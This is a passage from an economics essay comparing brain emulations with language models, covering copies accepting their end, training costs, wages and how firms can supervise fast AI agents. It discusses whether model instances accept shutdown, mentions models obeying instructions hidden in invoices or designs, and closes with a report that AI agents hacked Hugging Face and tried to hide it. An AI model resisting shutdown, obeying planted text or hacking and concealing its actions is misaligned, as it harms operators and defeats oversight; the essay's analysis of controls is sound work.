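The other advantage is loyalty. An organisation could test one saved emulation exhaustively, staff an army with copies of it, and replace each copy before experience changed its values. Two states that distrust each other could send out joint inspection teams and reset the inspectors afterwards, so that nobody took military secrets home. Shulman also imagines a war in which a first strike would destroy the enemy but retaliation would kill 90 percent of the attackers. People who care about their own survival would each face a 90 percent chance of death, whereas a superorganism could build new hardware and replace its lost members from saved copies.

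Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, that contracts, property and trade would give copies most of these benefits. Before it is copied, an em can agree to the terms of the copy's life, including that the copy will end when it no longer earns enough to support itself. This requires much less of the em than devotion to a group. Hanson also thought that a group would lose much of what its members learn if it kept their values identical by repeatedly going back to one saved mind. Copies become better at their jobs by adapting to them, and there may be no easy way to merge those adaptations. He expected somewhat larger organisations than today's, but none that spanned a civilisation.

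A reader of the post added that whether copies cooperate depends on which values they share. A thousand copies who all believe that the individual comes first have good reason to compete with one another.

Shulman also made the argument about intelligent software in general, in a talk titled *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (Oxford Martin School, 2010). Parts of it apply to language models. Developers already test one set of weights and then run it unchanged on thousands of machines. But models don't sleep or get bored, so there is less to gain from always using a fresh copy. Shared weights also don't give instances a shared goal, since instances of one model can work for rival firms, just as two copies of the same lawyer could represent opposite sides in court.

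### Would a copy made for an afternoon accept being ended?

Suppose Ana, an emulated accountant, has two tax returns due at six o'clock. At noon she makes a copy of herself to do one of them and then end. Will the copy still accept that plan at six?

Part of the answer comes from copying alone. The copy remembers everything Ana remembers, including agreeing to the plan. Ending the copy destroys one afternoon's memories, and Ana can still look after her children and finish whatever she had planned.

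How much people would mind a copy's end depends on what they fear about death. Hanson thought that some would mind it little more than being too drunk to remember a party, and that evolution would favour them. In The Age of Em, a typical em asks "Do I want to remember this?" instead of "Should I die?"

Karnofsky's *Imagining yourself as a digital person (two sketches)* makes the choice look harder. You wake up in a hotel room and learn from a video call with yourself that you are the temporary copy. You protest that you wanted to make a copy, not to be one. Your other self replies that it will be like any night's sleep, except that you lose one day's memories. If that doesn't persuade you, you can retire to a community of slow-running copies. You can also stay at full speed as a sort of identical twin, but then neither of you may ever make a temporary copy again.

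Shulman cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a related case, in which a machine destroys a person's body and builds an exact duplicate elsewhere. Slightly more than a third leaned towards saying that the person survives, and slightly fewer towards saying that she dies. Ana's copy is worse off than this traveller, because nobody will carry on from where it stops. Ana shares the copy's past, but she didn't live through its afternoon. Chalmers thinks that if someone were killed while a perfect twin lived on, the twin's survival might be "some consolation". Even a copy that expects to die may still agree to it for the sake of something it values more, as some soldiers do.

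Hanson's prediction could hold even if few people would accept ending as a temporary copy. Suppose one person in a hundred would accept it and makes a thousand temporary copies. The other 99 each make one, which refuses to end, and under Karnofsky's rule those 99 people can never make another. The willing person then accounts for 1,000 of the 1,099 copies, or 91 percent. Seeing most copies calmly accept their end, we might wrongly conclude that copying had removed people's fear of death.

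Retiring an em to a slow speed is less generous than it sounds. If cost is proportional to speed, an hour of a retiree's experience costs as much as an hour of a worker's, and retirement is cheap only because the retiree experiences so few hours each year. At a thousandth of human speed, a retired copy would experience about nine hours per calendar year. If em civilisation collapsed two years after the copy retired, the copy would have experienced less than a day of retirement.

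Now suppose an instance of a language model did the second tax return instead. The facts about copying still hold, and ending the instance may be even less final, since the operator can save its context and resume the conversation next week. But the instance doesn't remember agreeing to anything, had no life before noon, and has no children whom somebody else will look after. Evolution didn't give it a fear of death, although it may have learned something similar from human writing, or it may have an aim that being ended would frustrate.

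An employer of emulations selects among people who already differ in how they feel about being ended, whereas a developer trains the model. A model may learn to say it accepts being ended, but only tests of how models behave when they face shutdown can show whether its behavior matches what it says.

### How far to trust the forecast

Many readers doubt that economics can predict such a strange world. Karnofsky calls *The Age of Em* fascinating but often overly specific, and doesn't expect a real world of digital people to have much in common with it. Each added detail makes a forecast less likely to be entirely right. If a scenario has thirty details, each with an independent 90 percent chance of being right, the chance that all are right is about 4 percent.

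Hanson answers that past forecasters did foresee, at least dimly, what some disruptive technologies would do to society. He offers his scenario as a baseline for working out variations, and The Age of Em describes many of its conclusions as "weak guesses". This is a reasonable defence of the predictions that rely only on prices and self-interest, such as the one about contract lawyers. It is a less convincing defence of his prediction that ems will tend to be religious because productive people today tend to be. That correlation is found among people who have parents, neighbours and funerals, and may not hold without them.

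Selection raises a different problem. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing at Econlib (2016), asked why ems wouldn't mostly be copies of the most "robot-like" humans, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life. If they were, much of the detail about em society in Hanson's The Age of Em would be close to the opposite of the truth. The Age of Em does predict workaholics, but it says that nearly all ems would stay near the range of human variation, with friends and lovers. That seems too confident, because employers who choose a thousand people out of eight billion are choosing one in eight million, and such people may have little in common with those who are merely productive. In a 1994 essay, Hanson himself expected investors to look for capable people with the most "extreme and pliable values". Each em would still have a human mind, but the population could be very unlike humanity, so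 a conclusion about people in general might be wrong about ems even before anyone applies it to AI.

The forecast also assumed that emulations would come first. Hanson expected other kinds of AI to be less than halfway to human-level abilities when emulations arrived, but language models have long since passed that point and nobody has emulated a human brain. Brain mapping has progressed, but on a far smaller scale. In 2024, the FlyWire project published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. In 2025, the MICrONS project published one for a cubic millimetre of mouse brain, about a millionth the size of a human brain, with roughly half a billion connections. An emulation would also need to reproduce how each cell responds to signals and how connections change as the brain learns, which a wiring diagram doesn't fully show.

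### From emulations to language models

An emulation remembers the work it did the day before. Hanson's typical emulation has at least fifty years of experience, and its employer values the judgement it gained over that time. A language model, by contrast, retains only what someone saved from its earlier work or later trained into it.

A language model can also make unfamiliar mistakes. Employers have had centuries to learn how accountants go wrong when they are tired, bored or eager to please, and an emulated accountant would go wrong in the same ways. But a language model may obey an instruction hidden in a client's invoice, which an accountant would find odd.

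These differences affect even Hanson's central prediction, that ems would replace people in nearly all jobs. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), he explained that ems are similar enough to people to be close substitutes, so an em that is better at some jobs is probably better at most. When machines are very different from people, it is more plausible that machines will be better at many jobs and people at many others. Language models can prove famous theorems and still fail at routine office work, so their success in one job is weaker evidence about the next than an emulation's would be.

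| Conclusion about emulations | What it relies on | Does it apply to today's AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Training one worker can equip a million | Exact copying | Yes |
| Copies tend to make the same mistakes | Exact copying | Yes, and experiments have confirmed it |
| A copy can judge a secret and then forget it | Resetting | Yes, if the operator controls what gets out |
| Short-lived copies accept being ended | Human attitudes to death, and selection | Needs evidence about models' behaviour |
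| Copies of one mind are loyal to each other | Human feelings about oneself and one's kin | Needs evidence about models' aims |
| Copies replace people in nearly every job | A human range of abilities | Needs evidence for each kind of job |

The third row comes from a device that Hanson calls a "safe". Two ems each put a copy of themselves into a sealed computer, where one copy tells the other a secret. The computer sends out a single yes or no, and both copies end. An inventor and a buyer could do much the same today with a language model. If the inventor fears that the buyer will steal a design after seeing it, an instance of a model that the buyer trusts could read the design, report only whether it is worth the price, and then be deleted. A human expert could promise to keep the design secret but couldn't forget it. The arrangement works however the instance feels about being deleted,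 as long as it can't prevent the deletion. But the buyer needs to know how the model responds to a document written to sway it, because the inventor could hide a sentence in the design telling the model to say yes.

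## Is training an AI like educating a worker?

In Hanson's imagined economy of emulations, one person can learn a trade and a million copies can then practise it. Developers already do something similar with language models. A training run resembles an education in that it takes months, costs a lot and produces skills useful in many jobs. But once a model is trained, its developer can reproduce those skills by copying a file, whereas a school has to teach each new student from the beginning.

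### Skills as an investment

*Investment in Human Capital* (Becker, 1962) treated schooling and training as investments that people make in themselves, giving up income now to earn more later. In an article for Econlib, Becker puts this lost income at about three quarters of what an American college education costs students and their families. Economists call the resulting skills human capital because people can't part with their knowledge the way they can with shares or factories.

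The investment pays only while its owner works. Ben-Porath (1967), in *The Production of Human Capital and the Life Cycle of Earnings*, calculated what a skill is worth to someone with *n* years left before retirement. If the skill raises her income by *a* dollars a year, the interest rate is *r* and the skill deteriorates at rate *δ*, its value is

*a* × (1 − e^(−(*r* + *δ*)*n*)) / (*r* + *δ*).

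Suppose a skill brings in $10,000 a year, and *r* and *δ* add up to 5 percent. The skill is worth about $173,000 to someone with 40 working years left and $44,000 to someone with five, which helps to explain why people study when they are young. It would be worth $200,000 to someone who could work for ever, only 16 percent more than to someone with 40 years left. Becker similarly found that the return to college would rise only slightly if graduates never retired. So it makes little difference that an AI system never reaches retirement age. A much more important difference is that a million instances can use the same training at once.

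Training a worker also differs from training an AI in who keeps the return. Becker considered training that is equally useful in many firms, such as a doctor's. If it raises the value of her work by $20,000 a year, rival hospitals will offer her up to $20,000 more, and her own hospital will have to match them. The hospital gains nothing, so in a competitive market the trainee pays for the training herself, usually by accepting low wages while she learns. An AI company can pay for very general training and keep the return, because it owns the weights. However, it risks having the weights copied by a thief, who would get the skills of every instance, whereas a hospital that poaches a doctor gets only one doctor.

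### One training run, many instances

Suppose a model costs *F* dollars to train and *m* dollars to run for each human-equivalent hour, and that all its instances together work *n* hours. The average cost of an hour's work is then

*F*/*n* + *m*.

The table uses invented figures of $1 billion for *F* and $1 for *m*.

| Total hours worked | Training cost per hour | Average cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
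| 80,000 (one human career) | $12,500 | $12,501 |
| 1 billion | $1 | $2 |
| 100 billion | 1 cent | $1.01 |

A billion dollars can be a sensible price for training a model that will run as a million instances, though nobody would spend that much on educating one person. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI point out that companies often train a leading model on tens of thousands of chips but need only a few dozen to run each instance.

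Education also adds little to the hourly cost of skilled human work. A degree that costs $200,000, including lost income, adds $2.50 to each hour worked over a full career. The bigger problem is that education is slow. A country that needs 100,000 more nurses has to find 100,000 willing people and wait several years. To run 100,000 more instances of a model it already has, a company needs only enough chips, some of which it can free immediately by stopping less valuable work.

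### Why doubling computation can more than double output

If a country wants twice as many graduates, each with twice as much schooling, it has to provide four times as much schooling in total. An AI company that wants twice as many instances, each with twice as much training, needs only twice as much training computation, because all the instances share one training run.

Erdil and Besiroglu work out what follows from this. Let *T* be the computation a company spends on training a model, *I* the computation it spends on running it, and *f*(*T*, *I*) the resulting output. They make two assumptions. One is that twice as many instances of the same model produce twice as much, so that

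*f*(*T*, *I*) = *g*(*T*) × *I*,

where *g*(*T*) depends only on training. The other is that a company can exchange training for running. A less trained model can often match a better one by reasoning at greater length, or by trying a problem many times and keeping an answer that passes a check. If the company divides *T* by some number *x*, it can keep output the same by multiplying *I* by *x*^*c*:

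*f*(*T*, *I*) = *f*(*T*/*x*, *I* × *x*^*c*).

This holds for any *x*, so let *x* equal *T*. Then

*f*(*T*, *I*) = *f*(1, *I* × *T*^*c*) = *g*(1) × *I* × *T*^*c*.

Since *g*(1) is a constant, output is proportional to *I* × *T*^*c*. Doubling both kinds of computation therefore multiplies output by 2 × 2^*c*. Erdil and Besiroglu think that *c* is around 1, though with substantial uncertainty. Output quadruples if *c* is 1 and grows by a factor of about 2.8 if *c* is 0.5.

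The exchange usually works over only a few powers of ten, and it must eventually stop, because no amount of training will let a model write a token with less than about one arithmetic operation. But Erdil and Besiroglu show that the result still holds if companies keep the ratio of *T* to *I* within fixed limits, up to the point where more training no longer improves the model at the task.

It is reasonable to assume that twice as many instances produce twice as much at a help desk, where each instance serves a different customer, but this is doubtful for research, where workers duplicate each other's efforts. If output grows only as the number of instances to the power λ, the same derivation makes it proportional to (*I* × *T*^*c*)^λ. With *c* equal to 1, doubling both kinds of computation multiplies output by 2.6 if λ is 0.7, but by only 1.7 if λ is 0.4, so the increasing returns disappear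 in the second case.

Erdil and Besiroglu also hold prices constant. A company that quadruples its supply of translations will probably have to sell them for less. In a whole economy, other inputs also limit output. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* estimates that 1 percent more labour raises American output by about 0.6 percent. If that figure held for large changes, doubling the workforce with AI copies would raise output by only about half, because there would be no more factories or land.

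Erdil and Besiroglu's model of an economy run by AI avoids this limit by making computer chips the only capital. The chips never wear out, and all the AI systems' output goes into making more. Each time the number of chips doubles, accumulated training doubles too, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^*c*, so growth keeps accelerating. They call this a toy model, and it shows only the direction of copying's effect on growth.

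### Briefing and retraining

A trained model still knows nothing about a particular job. It may know contract law without knowing which clauses a client always refuses. New graduates have the same problem. Becker writes in his Econlib article that on-the-job training takes an hour or so for dishwashers and several years for engineers in a car plant. If it costs *B* dollars to prepare the context for a job, and instances use that context for *h* hours in total, the average cost becomes

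*F*/*n* + *B*/*h* + *m*.

Suppose an engineer who earns $100 an hour spends 40 hours writing down how her plant works. If one instance uses her notes for a single ten-hour task, they add $400 to the cost of each hour, far more than training or running the model. If a thousand instances use them for 100 hours each, they add 4 cents an hour. These figures leave out the computation each instance uses to read the notes. The benefit of copying therefore depends on how many instances do the same job, so it is greater for a call centre where a thousand identical posts can share one set of notes than for a family firm that has to write its own for a single bookkeeper.

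Models go out of date as well. Becker observed that people have less reason to invest in a skill that will soon be obsolete, because they have less time to benefit from it. An AI company can make up for a model's short life by running many copies. A million instances running day and night for one year do 8.76 billion hours of work, so the billion-dollar training run in the example would add only 11 cents to the cost of each hour, even if the company replaced the model after that year. With only ten instances, it would add more than $11,000. Rapid obsolescence is therefore a much more serious objection to training an expensive model for a rare specialty than to training one that millions of people use.

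Replacing a model also spreads new skills faster than replacing a generation of workers does. If careers last 40 years and only new graduates learn a new method, about a quarter of the profession will know it after a decade. A developer can move every instance to a new version in a day, though its customers then have to check that their old notes still work with that version.

### Software, superstars and machines

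The costs of training an AI are more like those of writing software than those of teaching. A software company writes a program once and sells it to any number of customers, so the comparison holds for the fixed cost, *F*. It is misleading about the running cost, *m*, because an ordinary program costs very little to run, while every hour of AI work uses chips that could be doing something else.

According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Perfectly competitive superstars*, the economist Sherwin Rosen traced the enormous incomes of a few people in some markets to two conditions. Lesser talent is a poor substitute for greater talent, and technology lets a few sellers serve the whole market. Before the phonograph, a town's best singer might be the best its people would ever hear, but recordings let them all listen to Enrico Caruso.

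AI meets the condition about technology very well, as long as there are enough chips, but it meets the condition about talent only in part. Ten mediocre singers don't add up to Caruso, but ten attempts by a mediocre model may be as good as one by a better model if somebody can check the answers. The number *c* measures how good a substitute the weaker model is. With *c* equal to 1, a model that had a tenth of the training needs ten times the computation to do the same work, so the owner of the better model can charge up to ten times as much for each unit of computation. Nobody could train a second Caruso, but if a rival company trains an equally good model, competition may push the price down towards *m*, leaving neither company with much to recover the cost of training.

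For wages, the most useful comparison is with machines, because investors build more machines whenever a machine earns more than it costs. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001) adds machines that can do human work to a standard model of economic growth. While such machines are too expensive to use, people do all the labour. Ordinary computers make them more productive, and wages rise with output per person. Once the machines are cheap enough, investors keep building them until a machine's earnings only just cover its cost, and a person who does the same work earns the same amount:

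yearly wage = *P* × (*r* + *d*).

Here *P* is the price of a machine that replaces one worker, *r* is the interest rate and *d* is the rate at which the price is falling. The owner has to recover both the interest and the machine's loss of value. If the machine costs $20,000, the interest rate is 5 percent and prices halve every two years, the wage is about $8,000 now and about $4,000 two years later.

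With figures Hanson considers conservative, the same model predicts that the economy grows by 4.3 percent a year before the change and 45 percent a year after it. People can still become rich if they own part of the capital. Wages can also keep rising if customers insist on human service for some jobs. If such jobs keep labour's weight in production at a fifth of its earlier level, the economy doubles every 27 months instead of every 18.

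### Will wages really fall?

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) agrees that AI will determine what human work is worth, but is more optimistic about total pay. He assumes that AI will eventually be able to do every kind of work, given enough computation, and that computation will grow without limit. A worker's pay then approaches the value of the computation needed to replace her. That value keeps falling with the price of computers in Hanson's model, but it settles at a constant level in Restrepo's because all output comes from work by people or computers, and more computation produces proportionally more output.

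Labour's share of income still approaches zero. Suppose ten billion people each do work that would take a computer 10¹⁸ operations a second, the upper end of Restrepo's range for a human brain. Once the world's computers can do 10³⁰ operations a second, labour receives at most about 1 percent of income.

Restrepo argues that total wages would nevertheless be higher than in a world without such AI. Workers could set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to produce. If an efficient economy keeps them outside that zone, their work must be worth at least as much outside it as inside. He admits that this argument can fail if both economies need another scarce input, such as land, because the AI economy could outbid the zone for it.

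Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, consider the benefit to workers much less certain. They point out that Restrepo compares full automation with no automation, whereas today's economy is already partly automated, and that wages have historically fallen when machines took over workers' most expert tasks. An accountant left with only data entry has to compete with many more people. Restrepo himself expects sudden losses if AI's abilities are what holds automation back. Workers who do the last task AI can't do earn a premium for their rare skill, and lose that premium when a model learns the task. Copying makes the loss abrupt, because after one successful training run, copies of the model can supply the whole market as fast as chips allow.

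Comparative advantage, the principle that people gain by specialising in what they do relatively best, doesn't prevent this. Suppose a lawyer earns $300 an hour and types twice as fast as her secretary. An hour of the secretary's typing saves her half an hour, so it is worth up to $150 to her. If an AI system that works as fast as the lawyer replaces her and costs $1 an hour to run, an hour of the secretary's typing is worth at most 50 cents, because the firm can run another instance for half an hour instead. The secretary still has a comparative advantage in typing, but the high wage depended on the lawyer's time being scarce. If chips are scarce, an hour of AI time costs more and the secretary's work is worth more too.

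### Jobs that AI cannot do

Human labour becomes much more valuable if AI can do only some of the necessary tasks. Suppose output requires two equally important tasks, done in amounts *a* and *b*, and equals 2/(1/*a* + 1/*b*). If both amounts are 1, output is 1. If AI raises *a* to 1,000 while people keep *b* at 1, output only doubles. But one more unit of *b* now adds about four times as much output, so pay for the second task quadruples. Even if everyone who used to do the first task moves to the second, pay per worker stays about four times as high.

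This is a simple case of the model in Jones and Tonetti (2026), *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, which calls the scarce tasks "weak links". They estimate that 87 percent of the growth in American business productivity between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared if machines had kept improving but taken over no new tasks. If AI continues the historical pattern, they expect yearly growth to reach only 2.5 percent by 2075. If it makes the whole economy develop like the computer industry, growth explodes, but not until around 2060. These numbers are preliminary, and they used an AI research tool to estimate which tasks firms had automated in each year. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to weak links.

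*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds essential physical tasks to Restrepo's theory. If computers can never do one of these tasks, people keep doing it no matter how much computation is available, and Restrepo's definition of an essential task implies that the task's value rises without limit as the economy grows. If the task can be automated but only at great expense, people keep doing it only while computation is limited. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) proposes that checking AI work is another bottleneck.

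AI can reduce labour's share of income without reducing wages. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), the elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily AI can replace workers. More AI reduces labour's share if σ is above 1, but it reduces wages only if σ is above 1/α, where α is the share of income that goes to other capital. If α is one third, wages rise as long as σ is below 3. Timing may matter too. In a model by Berg, Buffie and Zanna (2017) that treats robots as a separate kind of capital, real wages fall at first and may take generations to recover.

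These models all treat AI as something that does particular tasks, and to that extent the comparison with a worker holds. A fast bookkeeper, whether human or AI, makes a good salesperson more valuable because the firm can handle more sales. But economists can't assume that a rare skill will keep earning high pay, as they often can with people, because a company can add AI instances much faster than a university can add graduates.

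Bargaining power also changes. Nurses who strike can close a hospital because it can't replace them within a week, and a senior engineer can ask for a raise because she might take her knowledge to a competitor. An instance that stops working is easy to replace, and whoever controls the model receives the income from its work. But a hospital that runs its records on a thousand instances of one model depends on one supplier, which can raise the price for all of them at once. The supplier can charge more if the hospital would need a long time to brief a rival's model to do the same job.

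## Can people supervise AI the way managers supervise staff?

A hospital that uses a thousand instances of one model to manage its records has to check their work. It already knows how to supervise clerks. A manager reads only some of a clerk's work, answers her questions and can dismiss her if she is careless. These methods rely on assumptions about clerks that may not hold for the instances.

### How firms supervise people

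A manager's span of control is the number of people who report directly to her. If checking a piece of work takes as long as doing it, a manager who checks everything can supervise only one person. If she checks a random tenth, she can supervise ten. Spot checks also improve the work she doesn't check, because staff remember corrections. One correction can improve thousands of later pieces of work.

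Managers also save time by letting staff decide when they need help. In a model by the economist Luis Garicano, workers learn to solve common problems and pass the rare ones up to a manager who knows more. Suppose each worker meets one problem an hour and passes on a share *p* of them, and the manager spends *h* hours on each problem she receives. She can then supervise

*n* = 1/(*p* × *h*)

workers. If they pass on 5 percent of their problems and each takes her half an hour, she can supervise 40 people. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2014), in *Knowledge-based Hierarchies*, describe how economists have used such models to explain wage inequality, the growth of firms and offshoring. The method requires workers to recognise the problems they can't solve. Real workers sometimes fail to, but ten clerks have different gaps in their knowledge, so one may ask about something the others have been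 getting wrong.

Staff may also have different aims from their employer, who relies on them but can't fully observe what they do. Economists call this the principal–agent problem, where the employer is the principal and the employee is the agent. Collins, in *Organisational architecture and decision making*, describes the resulting trade-off. A firm can make every decision at the top and pay to gather the information there, or it can delegate and pay for incentives and controls, while still losing something through poor decisions.

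The threat of dismissal lets a manager deter fraud while checking only a fraction of the work. Suppose a clerk could gain *g* by cheating, would get caught with probability *p*, and would lose *L* if dismissed. Her expected loss from cheating exceeds her gain if *p* × *L* is greater than *g*. If her manager checks a tenth of her work and losing the job would cost her $50,000, the threat should deter any single fraud worth less than $5,000, including frauds in the work the manager doesn't check.

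### A hundred agents, two hundred reviewers

If a firm runs 100 AI agents, each at 20 times human speed, they produce 2,000 human-hours of work every hour. If checking work takes as long as a human would take to do it, checking a tenth of that output takes 200 hours, so the firm needs 200 reviewers working at any one time. If the agents run day and night and each reviewer works 40 hours a week, the firm has to employ 840 reviewers.

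| Workforce | Human-hours of work per hour | Reviewers needed to check a tenth | Share that ten reviewers can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people | 10 | 1 | All |
| 100 people | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| 100 agents at human speed | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| 100 agents at 20 times human speed | 2,000 | 200 | 0.5% |

Checking work is often quicker than doing it, although the table is based on equal times for both. If a reviewer can check ten hours of work in one hour, 20 reviewers are enough, and a program that checks formal proofs needs hardly any human time. But a reviewer who wants to know whether an agent misread a doctor's letter has to read the letter too.

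A firm doesn't need to check a fixed share of records to find a model's recurring mistakes. If a model makes a certain mistake in one record out of 1,000, a random sample of 3,000 records has a 95 percent chance of containing at least one example, whether the agents have written 100,000 records or 100 million. With people, the manager would need a separate sample for each clerk, because it is hard to infer one clerk's habits from another's. Instances of one model share their tendencies, so a single sample can reveal a fault in all of them. Sampling is therefore a better way to assess a model than to assess a large staff, but it is still a poor way to catch a single error that would kill a patient, such as a wrong dose.

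Speed limits escalation in the same way. An agent that works 20 times as fast meets 20 problems an hour, so Garicano's manager can supervise two agents instead of 40 people. For her to supervise 40 agents, they could pass on only 0.25 percent of their problems. They would have to be much more capable than her staff, and just as good at recognising what they can't do. If they all wrongly believe they understand some kind of case, none of them will ask about it.

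### Knight Capital and the flash crash

Trading firms met this difficulty early because their software already acted faster than people could watch it. On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital began using new code in the program that sent its orders to stock exchanges. According to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order against the firm by the SEC, the market regulator, a technician had failed to copy the code to one of eight servers. That server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new trading orders accidentally switched it on. The old code no longer detected when an order was filled, so it kept trading.

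In about 45 minutes, Knight's program turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight lost more than $460 million, about $10 million a minute.

Senior staff at Knight noticed a large position building up in one account as soon as the market opened. But their monitoring software didn't display the account's $2 million limit, sent no alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. Nothing enforced the limit automatically. Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty program, so its technicians searched for the cause while the orders continued. Engineers can change every copy of a program at once, so a mistaken fix can spread as quickly as a correct one. At one point the technicians removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and the old code started running on those servers too.

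People had also missed earlier chances to prevent the disaster, when they had time to act. From about 8:01 that morning, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, and the market didn't open until 9:30. The emails weren't designed as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have averted the losses. A second technician would have had days to do it, because Knight had begun installing the code on 27 July.

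Software, not a person, interrupted the flash crash of 6 May 2010. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program was set to make up 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that fast traders exchanged over 27,000 of these contracts in about 14 seconds. At 2:45:28, the exchange's software paused trading in them for five seconds, and prices then stabilised and began to recover. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, said the pause gave traders time to enter, change or cancel their orders.

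The pause did not require anyone at the exchange to understand the crash first. Regulators took almost five months to publish their explanation. But the pause covered only one market, and a second crisis, in individual shares, began at about the same time. The following month, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010), regulators approved five-minute halts for stocks whose price had swung by 10 percent within five minutes. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee thought the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short after a major news event.

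These programs were far simpler than today's AI agents, and a computer could detect signs of trouble by comparing numbers with a limit. A hospital has no single number that rises sharply when an agent starts to misread letters.

### When reviewers stop looking

Even if the firm hired two hundred reviewers, they might not be enough, because people check machines less carefully when the machines are usually right. Psychologists call this automation bias. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave people a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. People with the aid missed events that it failed to point out, and did worse at monitoring than people without it. They also followed its wrong recommendations when these contradicted instruments they knew to be accurate.

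People who supervise AI agents may also stop checking carefully. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its programming tool Claude Code approved 93 percent of the agent's requests for permission. That rate alone doesn't show whether they read the requests, because if only one request in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 percent. But someone who has approved the last 500 requests without finding a problem has little reason to study the next one.

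Reviewing AI's work carefully takes time. In a 2025 randomised trial by METR, 16 experienced programmers took 19 percent longer on their tasks when they could use AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them faster. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions and spent part of their time reading and correcting its code. AI tools have become much better since then, so reviewers now have fewer mistakes to fix, but they also have more code to read, and the remaining mistakes are probably harder to see.

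Economists distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which requires information and therefore time. A reviewer who approves an AI agent's work without having had time to understand it has only formal authority. The agent's output determines what happens, although her signature may settle who takes the blame.

### Slower agents, fewer permissions

A firm could slow its agents down. At human speed, the 100 agents would need only ten reviewers, but the firm would give up 95 percent of their output, and its competitors might not slow their own agents.

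Limits on particular actions slow an agent down much less. Suppose an agent can make at most ten payments an hour, of up to $500 each, and a person needs two hours to notice a fault and stop it. The firm can lose at most 10 × $500 × 2, or $10,000, and the agent can still read and calculate at full speed. Copying undermines this protection if the limit applies to each instance separately. A thousand instances with the same fault could lose $10 million while each stayed within its limit. The firm needs a limit on the total, and American rules already required brokers to have one when Knight's program failed.

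Narrow permissions also reduce the possible damage, and they suit AI better than people. An employee does many tasks and may resent having to ask for access each time. A firm can give an AI instance access to a single set of records for a single task, and withdraw it when the task ends. But an agent without permission to change a table of drug doses can't correct an error in it, so staff in a hurry will be tempted to grant more access than the work requires. Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* accepts some loss of this kind in principle, since it favours systems that work on specific problems "within limits" over ones with a high degree of autonomy.

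Many firms would rather let agents work freely and require approval only before irreversible steps. If one such step comes up in every 100 human-hours of work, the 100 fast agents need 20 approvals an hour, which one person can give at three minutes each. Waiting can also cost less than it does with staff, who draw wages while they wait for a manager, because an operator can save a waiting instance and use the chips for something else.

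Human approvals limit how quickly an agent can finish urgent work. If a task needs ten approvals in a row and each takes ten minutes, it will take at least 100 minutes however fast the agent is. *Delay Cost, Knowledge Hierarchy, and Wages* (Chen and Suen, 2015) finds that when problems become more urgent, firms do best to let employees at each level solve harder ones, with fewer layers of management and a wider span of control. The same reasoning would lead firms to let fast agents decide more for themselves. But in Chen and Suen's theory, lower-level employees also acquire more knowledge, whereas giving an agent more authority doesn't make it more competent.

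Irreversible steps are also hard to list in advance. For example, an agent can correct a wrong blood type in a patient's record until a surgeon relies on it.

An automatic halt doesn't have to wait for a person to react. Knight could have stopped its program automatically when the account passed $2 million, and it already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups. But a halt needs a measurable trigger, and sensitive triggers produce false alarms. If agents take 10,000 actions an hour and a monitor wrongly stops 1 percent of them, staff get 100 false alarms an hour and may soon ignore them. Stopping can also do damage, since an agent that halts while moving patient records may leave half of them in each system.

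Finally, AI systems can review other AI systems. Another 100 instances at the same speed could check everything the first 100 produce. If these reviewers referred 1 percent of it to people, 20 human reviewers would be enough, and they would see the most doubtful work instead of a random sample. Patel's automated firm goes further and uses copies of the chief executive as reviewers. But copies tend to make the same mistakes, so a reviewer should at least work from different evidence, such as the original letter instead of the first agent's summary. People would also need to check a sample of what the AI reviewers approved to find out what those reviewers miss.

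### Models as powerful insiders

In October 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said companies should treat advanced models as insider risks, as they do employees (Constantin, 2026, *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*). Anyone with access to important systems can make mistakes or be compromised by an attacker, so he isn't suggesting that models are malicious. Companies prepare for insider risks by establishing who their insiders are, limiting what they can reach, logging what they do and containing the damage.

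Nadella wants companies to keep these controls outside the model rather than rely on the supplier's assurances. No model should check its own work, audits should not depend on the model under review, and an authorised person should always be able to stop a model mid-task. Constantin considers transparent reasoning "non-negotiable" but insufficient, because nobody yet knows how to make a model's outputs reliably faithful.

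Most of this advice still applies to AI, because it doesn't require the supervisor to keep up with the work. A clerk without a key to the pharmacy can't take drugs from it, however fast she works, and the same is true of an instance without access to the pharmacy's software. Auditors can read a log a week later, and a log of 2,000 human-hours can be as complete as a log of one. Logs may matter even more for AI, since nobody can question an instance after it has ended unless somebody saved it. They need to be stored where the agents can't change them. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026), Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, said that about 700 OpenAI agents had hacked the software platform Hugging Face in July and had sometimes tried to hide what they had done.

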